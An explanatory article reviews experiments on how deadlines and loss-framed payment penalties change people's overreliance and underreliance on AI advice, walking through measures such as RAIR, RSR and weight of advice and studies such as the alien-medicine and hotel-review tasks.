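# How time pressure and the threat of losing money change people's reliance on AI advice

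## What are appropriate reliance, time pressure and payment pressure?

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction study it because people in many jobs, such as doctors who screen for breast cancer and bank staff who assess loans, now make decisions with advice from AI systems that sometimes make mistakes. In most of their experiments, participants have had as long as they liked and lost little or nothing by being wrong. People outside the laboratory often decide under more pressure. An emergency doctor is short of time, and an investor who acts on a bad forecast loses money. A small number of researchers have therefore added a deadline or a financial penalty for errors to see how people's use of AI advice changes.

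In one task used in this research, a participant reads a short hotel review and decides whether it is genuine or deceptive, meaning that the writer never stayed at the hotel (*To Err Is AI!*, 2024). The reviews usually come from a collection of 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews and 800 fakes written by paid online workers, covering 20 Chicago hotels (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, 2018). One review contains the line "Swissotel was the cleanest hotel I have ever stayed in!" Suppose a participant finds this too enthusiastic and answers "deceptive". She then sees the AI's answer, "genuine", and must decide whether to change hers. In one version of the task, a timer has been counting down from 30 seconds. In another, a wrong answer will cost her 80 cents. Haduong and Smith used both versions in a single experiment (*How Performance Pressure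 Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 2024).

### Two ways to misuse advice

If the review is fake and she switches to "genuine", she has followed wrong advice, which is overreliance. If the review is genuine and she sticks to "deceptive", she has rejected right advice, which is underreliance. Both terms describe what people do, not how they feel. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about trust would not show that this customer relies on the advice.

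Researchers disagree about whether it is overreliance when the AI agrees with a person's existing mistake. Suppose the participant had answered "genuine" from the start, the AI agreed, and both were wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older definition, which counts this as overreliance because the final answer matches the wrong advice. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases on the grounds that the AI only confirmed a mistake she had already made. Overreliance rates from the two groups of studies are therefore not directly comparable.

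Reducing overreliance (following wrong advice) can easily increase underreliance (rejecting right advice), and vice versa. In an invented example, a participant and the AI disagree on 100 reviews. Each review has only two possible answers, so either the AI or the participant is always right. The AI is right on 60 reviews and the participant on 40. If she switches to the AI's answer 70% of the time, without being able to tell which advice is right, she follows 28 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 18 pieces of right advice, making 46 errors. If a warning that the AI makes mistakes lowers her switching rate to 40%, she follows 16 pieces of wrong advice and rejects 36 pieces of right advice, making 52 errors. The warning made her less ready to follow the AI in general but did not change her discrimination, which is her ability to tell right advice from wrong.

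If people in an experiment follow more wrong advice under a deadline, they may have become worse at judging advice, or they may agree with the AI more often, including when it is right. An experimenter can tell which only by measuring both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

Following wrong advice may not always be a failure. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors show no pattern a person could detect, checking each case is pointless, and the best policy is to defer to whichever party is right more often. They mention an earlier definition, from research on automation, under which a person who is right half the time should always defer to a machine that is right 99% of the time. A deadline adds to the case for deferring. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues,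 2024) notes that accepting a correct recommendation saves time, so a hurried person who checks less may be making a reasonable trade. Some rise in overreliance under time pressure could result from a sensible strategy, though this depends on how often the AI is right and how serious its errors are.

### Why experimenters ask for a first answer

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter has to know what the person thought beforehand. Experimenters usually use the judge-advisor procedure, in which a person answers alone, sees advice, then gives a final answer. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor" only supplies input. Psychologists first used the procedure to study advice between people, and Haduong and Smith credit it to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995).

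In a recent example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they predicted and rated their confidence again.

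Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant who agrees with the AI changed her mind or held that view all along. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference matters ethically as well as statistically. A physician who would have found a cancer alone but misses it because of incorrect AI advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed it anyway.

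Experiments that follow this procedure have an answer-first design (also called "human-first" or "AI-after"), in which people see AI advice only after giving a first answer. In an advice-first design ("AI-first" or "AI-before"), the advice appears with the question. Raees and Papangelis found answer-first or similar multi-step designs in 20 of their 22 studies. Only four showed the advice with the question, often as one part of a larger set of experiments.

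Answer-first designs are convenient for measuring reliance, but they also affect it. People who must answer first have to think about the case before they can accept the advice. Researchers call any design with this effect cognitive forcing, and some recommend it as a remedy for overreliance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier research in which answering first helped people resist wrong recommendations, but experts who answered first also used the AI less when it was more accurate than they were. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that experts who have already put time and effort into their own answer may pay less attention to the recommendation. They cite *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and Lungren, 2022), which compared the two orders in radiology by showing the AI's findings either at the start of a session or after the radiologist's provisional decision.

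Having participants answer before they see the AI's advice makes the experiments harder to apply to workplaces. When a recommendation is on the screen from the start, a hurried worker doesn't have to form her own view first, so the experiments may well understate how much a deadline would increase overreliance there.

### How experimenters create the two pressures

Time pressure means a deadline or visible timer that makes people feel they must decide faster than they otherwise would. People can feel this pressure without running out of time. Haduong and Smith paid participants a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer only if it came within 30 seconds. The timer stayed on the screen and counted into negative numbers after time ran out.

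Swaroop and colleagues gave participants a puzzle in which they played doctors and chose medicines for sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules. Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One showed the time left in the session. The other counted down a "recommended" 60 seconds for each patient, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then ran negative. When participants answered before seeing the advice, they had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider afterwards. The researchers added the timer for each patient so that people would feel hurried throughout the session, not only towards the end.

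The two tasks penalized slowness differently. In the hotel-review task, participants who exceeded the time limit on a review lost the chance to earn 50 cents for it, so the time condition also put money at stake. In the alien task, slow participants lost nothing on the current patient, but they had less time for the next ones and perhaps a smaller chance of winning the $3 prize for the best performer in their group.

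Payment pressure means that the experimenter reduces participants' pay for each error or for low accuracy, and presents the reduction as a loss. Haduong and Smith paid 50 cents for every correct answer in their baseline condition. Under payment pressure, they also took away 80 cents for every wrong answer. This raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30. A participant who guessed at random would on average gain 25 cents per review in the baseline condition and lose 15 cents under payment pressure.

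The reason for using a deduction is loss aversion, a concept from behavioural economics that describes people's tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. It differs from risk aversion, which is a preference for a safe sum over a gamble with the same average payout. Loss aversion is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between uncertain outcomes. A common estimate is that losses count about twice as much as equal gains, so the 80-cent deduction would matter to a participant about as much as a missed gain of $1.60. Some academics criticise the concept, so the factor of two is best treated as a rough guide.

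Loss framing applies this idea to payment by describing the money as something to lose through errors rather than something to earn through correct answers. An employer with ten reviews to check could promise a worker 50 cents for each correct answer, or hand over $5 at the start and take back 50 cents for each mistake. A worker who gets eight right ends up with $4 either way, but if loss aversion holds, the second arrangement should feel more pressing. Haduong and Smith chose a loss framing because earlier research pointed to this effect. But besides changing the wording, their deduction raised the stakes, meaning how much a participant gained or lost by being right rather than wrong.

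### What the researchers expected

Haduong and Smith predicted that time limits would make people's reliance on the AI less appropriate, and that the threat of losing money would make it more appropriate.

Checking advice takes effort, and a deadline leaves less time for it. Swaroop and colleagues explain the effect more specifically through anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to have too much influence on a judgement. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it by thinking, and under time pressure they may stop adjusting too early. If an AI recommendation works as an anchor, a hurried person will end up too close to it, which causes an error only when the recommendation is wrong. The researchers therefore expected a deadline to increase overreliance in advice-first designs, but not necessarily in answer-first ones, where the person has already done some thinking.

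In an answer-first design, the quickest course is often to keep the first answer and barely read the advice. A deadline could then increase underreliance, and the anchor would be the person's own opinion. The anchoring argument does not cover this possibility.

Haduong and Smith expected the threat of losing money to make people take more care. They thought this pressure would act as a form of cognitive forcing, so that participants would spend longer on each decision. If participants used the extra time to compare the advice with the evidence in the review, discrimination should improve. But a careful person might also become suspicious of the AI in general, or decide that it is safer to defer to it, and either response would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Extra care may also help little when a task is very hard. Haduong and Smith put unaided human accuracy on these reviews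 at 55%, close to chance, and a participant who has no reliable signs to look for may gain little from looking longer.

### Comparing the same people or different people

In a within-subjects design, each participant works under every condition, and the researchers compare her behaviour with and without pressure. In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition, so the researchers compare groups instead.

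Within-subjects designs need fewer participants than between-subjects designs, because differences in skill or temperament between people largely cancel out. But they are prone to carry-over. Someone who has just worked against a timer may keep hurrying after it is gone, which would make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it is. Between-subjects designs avoid this problem. Swaroop and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind. In the first, participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. In the second, each participant worked for a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none. Haduong and Smith used a within-subjects design in which every participant went through the baseline, payment and time conditions in random order. Random ordering spreads any carry-over across the conditions but does not remove it.

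## How do researchers measure overreliance and underreliance?

Haduong and Smith scored participants with two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) used the same ratios in an experiment on larger bonuses and more serious diagnoses. Both ratios cover only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which a person gives up a wrong answer for right advice:

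RAIR = (cases where she was first wrong, the AI was right and she ended up right) ÷ (all cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right)

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she keeps a right answer when the advice is wrong:

RSR = (cases where she was first right, the AI was wrong and she ended up right) ÷ (all cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong)

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1. A higher RAIR means less underreliance, and a higher RSR means less overreliance. A participant who was first wrong on ten reviews where the AI was right, and then switched to the AI's answer on three of them, has a RAIR of 0.3. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as a theoretical goal that people will rarely reach, since some AI errors follow no pattern.

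Both denominators depend on the person's own first answers, which causes a problem in research on pressure. A timer that starts when the review appears may make first answers more careless. Careless mistakes are easy to correct, so RAIR could rise under a deadline because more of the cases in its denominator are easy ones. Readers can check for this if researchers report the accuracy of first answers in each condition.

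In Johnson's study, participants diagnosed 40 X-rays of virtual creatures without AI, then diagnosed the same 40 in a new order with AI advice. In pilot studies, people did not notice the repeats. This makes participants less likely to cling to their first answer than if they had given it seconds earlier. But people who are guessing will often change their answer the second time even if they ignore the AI, and the ratios count that change as a response to advice.

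### Simpler measures

The overreliance rate is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final answer agrees with the AI. Researchers can calculate it without asking for an answer before the advice, so it also works in studies that show the advice first. Raees and Papangelis found a measure of overreliance in 13 of the 22 studies they reviewed, but a matching measure of underreliance in only eight. RAIR appeared in ten and RSR in nine.

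The overreliance rate can count coincidental agreement as reliance. On a task with two possible answers, a person who guesses without seeing the advice will agree with wrong advice about half the time. An overreliance rate of 50% could therefore come from someone who does not rely on the AI at all. The choice of measure can also affect a study's conclusion. In Johnson's experiment, the overreliance rate differed significantly between the low-stakes and raised-stakes groups, but the difference in RSR narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

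*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists other measures alongside RAIR and RSR. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. A third measure, the share of initial disagreements that end in a right answer, does, but it combines overreliance and underreliance into one number.

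For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant estimates that a hotel room costs $200 a night, the AI says $300, and she settles on $250. She moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. If the room really costs $240, her first answer was $40 off, the advice was $60 off, and her final answer is $10 off. Using the advice improved her estimate even though the advice was less accurate than her first answer, so sorting responses into accepting and rejecting advice does not suit this kind of task.

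The formula does not include the true price, so a high weight could reflect good judgement or blind trust. To tell which, researchers have to compare the weights people give to accurate and inaccurate advice. The formula can also produce extreme weights when the first answer is close to the advice. Someone who starts at $200, hears $202 and ends at $210 gets a weight of 5. If the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

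### A worked example with eight reviews

Suppose a participant judges eight reviews and the AI is right on four of them. Her first answers are right on two of the reviews the AI gets right and two of the reviews it gets wrong. She and the AI then agree on four reviews, two of which they both get wrong. They disagree on the other four, where the AI is right on two and she is right on two.

The table gives the scores for four ways of using the advice. In every row, she keeps her answer when the AI agrees with it. The figures for the random switcher are averages.

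| How she uses the advice | RAIR | RSR | Overreliance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 2/2 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Never follows it | 0/2 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 50% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Switches at random on half the disagreements | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 3/4 = 75% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Discriminates perfectly | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 50% | 6/8 = 75% |

The perfect discriminator still gets two reviews wrong because she and the AI made the same mistake and nothing prompted her to reconsider. She has the same overreliance rate as the person who never follows advice. Accuracy differs between those two people but is the same for the first three, who behave very differently.

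Accuracy also changes only slightly here when people change how they use advice. Only two of the eight reviews count towards RAIR, so if RAIR rises by 10 percentage points and RSR stays the same, accuracy rises by 2.5 points.

### Readiness or discrimination?

In the first three rows, RAIR and RSR add up to 1. This holds for anyone who is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. If such a person switches in 30% of disagreements, their RAIR is 0.3 and their RSR is 0.7. If that rate rises to 50%, both become 0.5.

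RAIR is the rate at which people switch to right advice, and 1 − RSR is the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. The gap between these rates roughly measures how well people tell right advice from wrong. When RAIR goes up and RSR goes down by a similar amount, people have become readier to follow advice. When both go down, people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, and when both go up, their reliance has improved. If RAIR and RSR move in opposite directions by clearly different amounts, people's readiness to follow advice and their ability to judge it have probably both changed.

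*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contains a clear case of increased readiness to follow AI advice. When the AI's explanations included examples, RAIR was higher than with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and RSR was lower than with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.3% to 32.9% for the rise in RAIR.

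The same comparison casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people could recognise wrong advice. They took the 72% RSR of their control group, who saw advice without explanations, as a sign of this ability. But the group's RAIR was 30%, which means these participants switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28%. They seldom changed their answers and barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

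A second group saw the AI's advice with the words that had influenced its prediction highlighted. Their RAIR was 39% and their RSR 69%, which widened the gap from about 1 point to about 8. Schemmer and colleagues argued that the highlights did more than make people readier to follow the AI, since that would also have reduced RSR significantly. However, they tested each ratio separately, and a fall in RSR too small to reach significance may still be real. It would be better to test whether the gap itself changed.

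*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The researchers therefore warn against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than not, people can make more appropriate decisions just by following it more.

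### How much can a few cases show?

Haduong and Smith gave each participant eight reviews per pressure condition, with the AI right on four and wrong on four, as in the worked example. If people's first answers are right 55% of the time, RAIR is calculated from an average of 1.8 cases per person and RSR from 2.2. With two cases, a single decision changes a ratio by 50 percentage points.

Some participants will have no cases from which to calculate RAIR or RSR. If initial accuracy is 55%, about 9% of people would be right at first on all four reviews where the AI was right, so researchers couldn't calculate their RAIR. About 4% would have no cases for RSR. Researchers must then drop these people from the affected measure or fill in a value.

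Averaging over many people reduces the noise in RAIR scores, but a substantial amount can remain. Suppose everyone's true RAIR is 0.5 and each person has two relevant cases. Chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 35 points. With 100 people in each condition, the standard error would be about 3.5 points for each average and about 5 points for the difference between two conditions. A difference of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance. Haduong and Smith had about 100 people in each of three groups, one that saw no explanations of the AI's advice and two that saw different kinds, and they report declines of 5 to 8 points under payment pressure.

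One solution is to give each person more cases, though this makes the session longer and more tiring. Another is to analyse individual decisions instead of personal scores. Johnson modelled the probability that each decision was a correct use of advice, accounting for differences between participants and between X-rays. Such a model gives less weight to a person with one relevant case than to a person with six, and researchers don't have to invent a score for anyone.

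### Why the AI's accuracy on the chosen cases matters

The AI models in both hotel-review experiments were right on about 86% of reviews in testing, but Schemmer and colleagues and Haduong and Smith picked reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. This made sense because, with an 86% accurate AI, a set of eight reviews would contain about one piece of wrong advice, and RSR would often be impossible to calculate.

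The choice affects whether always following the AI counts as good behaviour. Someone who does this scores 50% in these experiments but would score 86% on ordinary reviews. She would score 70% in Johnson's experiment, where the advice was right on 28 of 40 X-rays.

If a deadline makes people switch to the AI's answer on 50% of disagreements instead of 30%, with no change in discrimination, their accuracy on a balanced set stays the same because they gain as many right answers as they lose. In 100 ordinary reviews, the AI might be right on 86, and a person's first answers might be right on half of those 86 and half of the other 14. She is then wrong and the AI right on 43 reviews, while the reverse is true on only seven. Switching more often gains her about nine right answers and loses her between one and two, so she makes better decisions even though her RSR falls by 20 points.

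Participants in the hotel-review experiments could not easily work out which situation they were in. Neither team told them how accurate the AI was, and they got no feedback after the practice reviews. Haduong and Smith included one right and one wrong piece of advice in the practice reviews, but this was at best a weak hint. A participant who brought a reasonable trust in AI from everyday life could have ended up with a poor RSR just because they didn't know how accurate this AI was.

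### Separating two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. They point to a contradiction in earlier research. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow the advice more. But when researchers count errors case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people should follow AI advice less.

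They propose instead judging a choice by what was likely when the person made it. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right on a case and the person has a 60% chance, following the AI is the better choice, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

The method starts from the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. Guo and colleagues then compare her score with three others:

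- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person's first answers, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
- The constrained score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as the participant did, but can choose the best cases for doing so.

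From these they calculate two losses, each as a share of the most that combining the two sets of answers could add:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained score − participant's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the worked example, the baseline is 50%. If the reviews contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 75%. The random switcher sides with the AI on two of the four disagreements, which is the ideal number, so her reliance loss is 0. But they aren't the right two, so her discrimination loss is 1. The person who always follows the AI and the person who never does both have a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0, because even an ideal decision-maker at either reliance level would score only 50%. A discrimination loss of 0 therefore doesn't show that someone can tell good advice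 from bad, since she may never have tried to.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. In the reanalysis, people did side with the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so persuading people to trust the AI less would have achieved little.

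In a second reanalysis, Guo and colleagues used data from Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), which had asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. People saw the advice first in one version and gave their own answer first in the other, and the original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two. The reanalysis found a lower reliance loss in the answer-first version but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

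The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is a different text. In their main estimates, Guo and colleagues assume that an ideal reader could have known each outcome from the case, which sets the benchmark too high. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. On hotel reviews, where people do little better than chance, the true benchmark could be well below 75%. If so, much of the apparent discrimination loss would be unavoidable. The framework also applies only to choices between two answers, not to numerical estimates in which people settle on a value between them.

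Payment pressure fits the framework easily. Taking away 80 cents for a wrong answer makes errors more expensive, but the best choice is still the answer more likely to be right, so an ideal decision-maker would act the same way. Time pressure fits less well because the ideal decision-maker is assumed to read and think without spending time or effort. Some of what the method counts as discrimination loss under a deadline could therefore be accuracy that people gave up to save time.

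### When people do more than accept or reject

All these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Offloading Score* that the measures fail when someone works with an AI tool over many exchanges, as programmers now do. Their offloading score estimates how much of the work the person handed over to the tool. Software records the steps she took, and a language model estimates how many steps an average person would have needed without the tool. If she took 10 steps and the estimate is 16, the score is (16 − 10) ÷ 16, or 0.375.

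A high score doesn't necessarily mean overreliance. Padmakumar and colleagues also asked their 40 programmers ten questions about how their finished code worked. Programmers with higher scores generally understood their code less well, but some with fairly high scores understood it well, apparently because they had used the tool to learn.

To validate the score, Padmakumar and colleagues gave half of the programmers one hour and the other half four hours. The one-hour group scored higher, but the share of AI-written code that people kept did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, so they treated the higher scores as a sign that their measure worked. The experiment therefore isn't independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

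## Do time limits make people follow wrong AI advice more often?

Researchers often assume that people rely more on AI advice when they are short of time. Padmakumar and colleagues made this assumption when they used a deadline to validate their offloading score. Some support comes from older research on automated decision aids (software that recommends an action or flags a possible target). *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an aid. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicles to assign to missions.

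In the vehicle experiment, people caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The luggage experiment is weaker evidence. Its participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, but the shorter limit hurt their performance with or without the aid, so they may have done worse because they searched poorly, not because they deferred more. Swaroop and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time relied more on their own knowledge and accepted the AI's recommendation less. Swaroop and colleagues set out to test how time pressure affects reliance under the two common ways of presenting AI advice, which these experiments had not settled.

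### The alien-medicine puzzles

Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study solved puzzles in which they chose one of five medicines for each alien by applying that alien's own rules. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog caused low blood pressure, and an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquilizers. Tranquilizers therefore treated four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also satisfied the rules but treated only three, and the other medicines were wrong. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a valid but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one.

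The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, which gave it an accuracy of 0.70 on the same scale. It always recommended the best medicine in its first two recommendations, because earlier research had found that wrong advice in the first few interactions can make people distrust an AI. Each recommendation came with a short reason, such as "low blood pressure", that participants could check against the rules.

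The study had four conditions: no AI, advice-first, answer-first and mixed. In the mixed condition, each puzzle came at random with no advice, advice first or advice afterwards. The timers showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien, but participants could go over it.

Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations for which the participant gave the same answer as the AI. This is broader than following wrong advice. A hurried participant who sees "vitamins", checks that vitamins satisfy the rules and prescribes them counts as overreliant, even though the treatment works. About half of the recommendations in the measure were inferior but workable, and the main results do not separate them from the wrong ones.

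In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without timers. In the advice-first condition, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). It rose by similar amounts in the answer-first condition, from 37% to 42%, and in the mixed condition, from 59% to 65%. These figures alone don't support the prediction that a deadline would increase overreliance.

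### Behaviour that outlasted the timer

Swaroop and colleagues analyzed the blocks separately and found that people who began without a timer behaved differently in their second untimed block than in their first. They had completed a timed block in between. They kept working fast after the timers were gone, and their later untimed blocks resembled timed ones in most respects.

Practice could explain the effect, because people speed up at any puzzle as they get used to it. The alternating design can't rule this out, because nobody did two untimed blocks in a row. But the second experiment, in which each person worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or with none, makes practice an unlikely explanation for the whole effect. Its untimed advice-first participants took an average of 76 seconds per alien, while people with just as much total practice in the first experiment took 48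 seconds in their untimed blocks. The timed averages hardly differed between the experiments, at 41 and 39 seconds. Overreliance followed the same pattern, with timed rates of 59% in the second experiment and 56% in the first, but untimed rates of 41% and 51%. The experiments differed almost entirely in the untimed condition, as they would if the effect of the timers carried over into untimed blocks. The short blocks may have contributed too, since five minutes could feel hurried even without a clock on the screen.

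Carry-over from timed blocks could have hidden most of the effect in the first experiment. Half of the participants had blocks in the order untimed, timed, untimed, timed, and the other half had the reverse, so only one in four untimed blocks came before any exposure to a timer. If hurried behaviour persisted completely, the other three would look just like timed blocks, and the experiment would show only a quarter of the true difference. The second experiment found a difference of 18 points, a quarter of which is 4.5, and the first found 5. The match is partly luck because the standard errors are so large, but it suggests that the two experiments may have found the same effect.

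Any study that puts the same people through timed and untimed blocks has this problem to some degree. Even with random ordering, about half of the participants will do the untimed block after the timed one. If such a study finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that time pressure does nothing, and if it finds an effect, it may underestimate it. Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment and the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) both used this design. In the hotel-review experiment, people under time pressure kept fewer of their right answers when the advice was wrong (lower RSR), and those who saw explanations also took up less right advice (lower RAIR), though chance could have produced some of the changes in RSR. In the pathology experiment, people gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it.

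Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing only each person's first block, but this makes the study between-subjects and leaves less data. Giving everyone the untimed block first would prevent the timed block from affecting it, but then any effect of the timer would be confounded with practice and fatigue.

### A clear rise when the advice comes first

The second experiment had 316 participants, or about 46 in each combination of AI condition and time pressure.

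| Condition | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 |
| Answer-first | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 |
| Mixed | 50% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time limits raised the rate at which they followed wrong advice by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Based on the standard errors, the plausible range is roughly 7 to 29 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

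Accuracy changed much less than overreliance did. The AI gave wrong or inferior advice on about 40 of every 100 aliens, so an 18-point rise means hurried participants matched about seven more of these recommendations per 100 aliens. Their average score fell by only 0.03, which could be chance. Accuracy also did not differ detectably between the three AI conditions, with or without timers. Inferior medicines earned half marks, which would have limited how much overreliance lowered scores, and people may have offset some of the drop by accepting more of the AI's good advice.

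Swaroop and colleagues did not measure how often people rejected correct advice, so the 18-point rise could mean that people became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice, or that they became more willing to accept advice in general.

Part of the rise may also be coincidental agreement. People in the advice-first condition gave no answer before seeing the advice, so it's unclear whether the advice changed their choice. Without AI, hurried people scored 0.51 and unhurried people scored 0.66. If a deadline makes people settle for the first medicine that fits the rules, they will choose the inferior medicine more often even without advice, and sometimes the AI will have recommended the same one.

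Despite the overreliance, people under time pressure who saw the AI's advice first scored 0.74, well above the 0.51 of people without AI, and took slightly less time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which concerns AI support in emergency medicine, interprets the experiment as a sign that showing recommendations first may give a better balance of speed and accuracy when people are in a hurry. That interpretation is reasonable when the AI scores 0.70 and hurried people alone score 0.51. It would not hold if the AI were worse than its users, or if one wrong answer did far more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

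It is less certain that the effect of time limits depended on whether the advice came before or after participants' own answers. The rise in overreliance was statistically significant in the advice-first condition and not in the answer-first condition, where it was 8 points, but this does not show that the two rises differ. The gap between them is 10 points, with a standard error of nearly 9. A direct comparison of the timed groups gives better evidence that order mattered, since advice-first participants overrelied more than answer-first ones (p = 0.04). Without timers, the AI conditions did not reliably differ.

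In the mixed condition, overreliance fell slightly under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues connect this with a scarcity effect reported by Noti and Chen, in which people rely more on AI advice when they see it only some of the time. Without timers, mixed-condition participants overrelied more on advice that came with the puzzle than people who always got it that way (p = 0.001), but with timers this difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance and that scarcity added nothing. If so, a deadline has less effect on people who already rely heavily on the AI.

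### Less time before the advice, or less time after it

When people answer before seeing AI advice, a deadline can shorten the time they have to form their own view, to reconsider it, or both. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. Participants in spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks first answered without AI, within a limited observation time. They then had limited time to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer.

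In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of shortening the earlier observation time depended on the task, and the researchers note that it did not consistently increase reliance. People also tended to stick to their first answers.

This fits the idea that hurried people keep their first answer because that is quickest. If so, a tight limit after the advice would stop people from following wrong advice, but also from using right advice. Cao and colleagues' main result is about how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It is therefore evidence that time limits changed how readily people followed advice, but it doesn't show whether they changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

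The two sets of experiments are consistent if deadlines make people more likely to stick with whichever answer is already in place. Hurried people would then overrely on the AI when its recommendation is on the screen from the start, but keep their own answer when they have committed to one first. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it within one experiment, and one of Swaroop and colleagues' results doesn't fit it well. Their participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider, yet their overreliance rose under time pressure, from 36% to 44%, instead of falling. Swaroop and colleagues note that they applied time pressure to both phases at once, so the result depends on how hurried people felt in each. The rise could also be due to careless first answers that happened to match the AI's poor advice.

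Johnson recorded how long people took over each virtual creature's X-ray when they had AI advice. When people took longer, they rejected right advice more often, but they also more often kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. They followed the AI less in both cases, which fits Swaroop and colleagues' finding that people followed it more when timed. However, Johnson set no deadline. People may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice, in which case the doubt would explain both the delay and the rejection.

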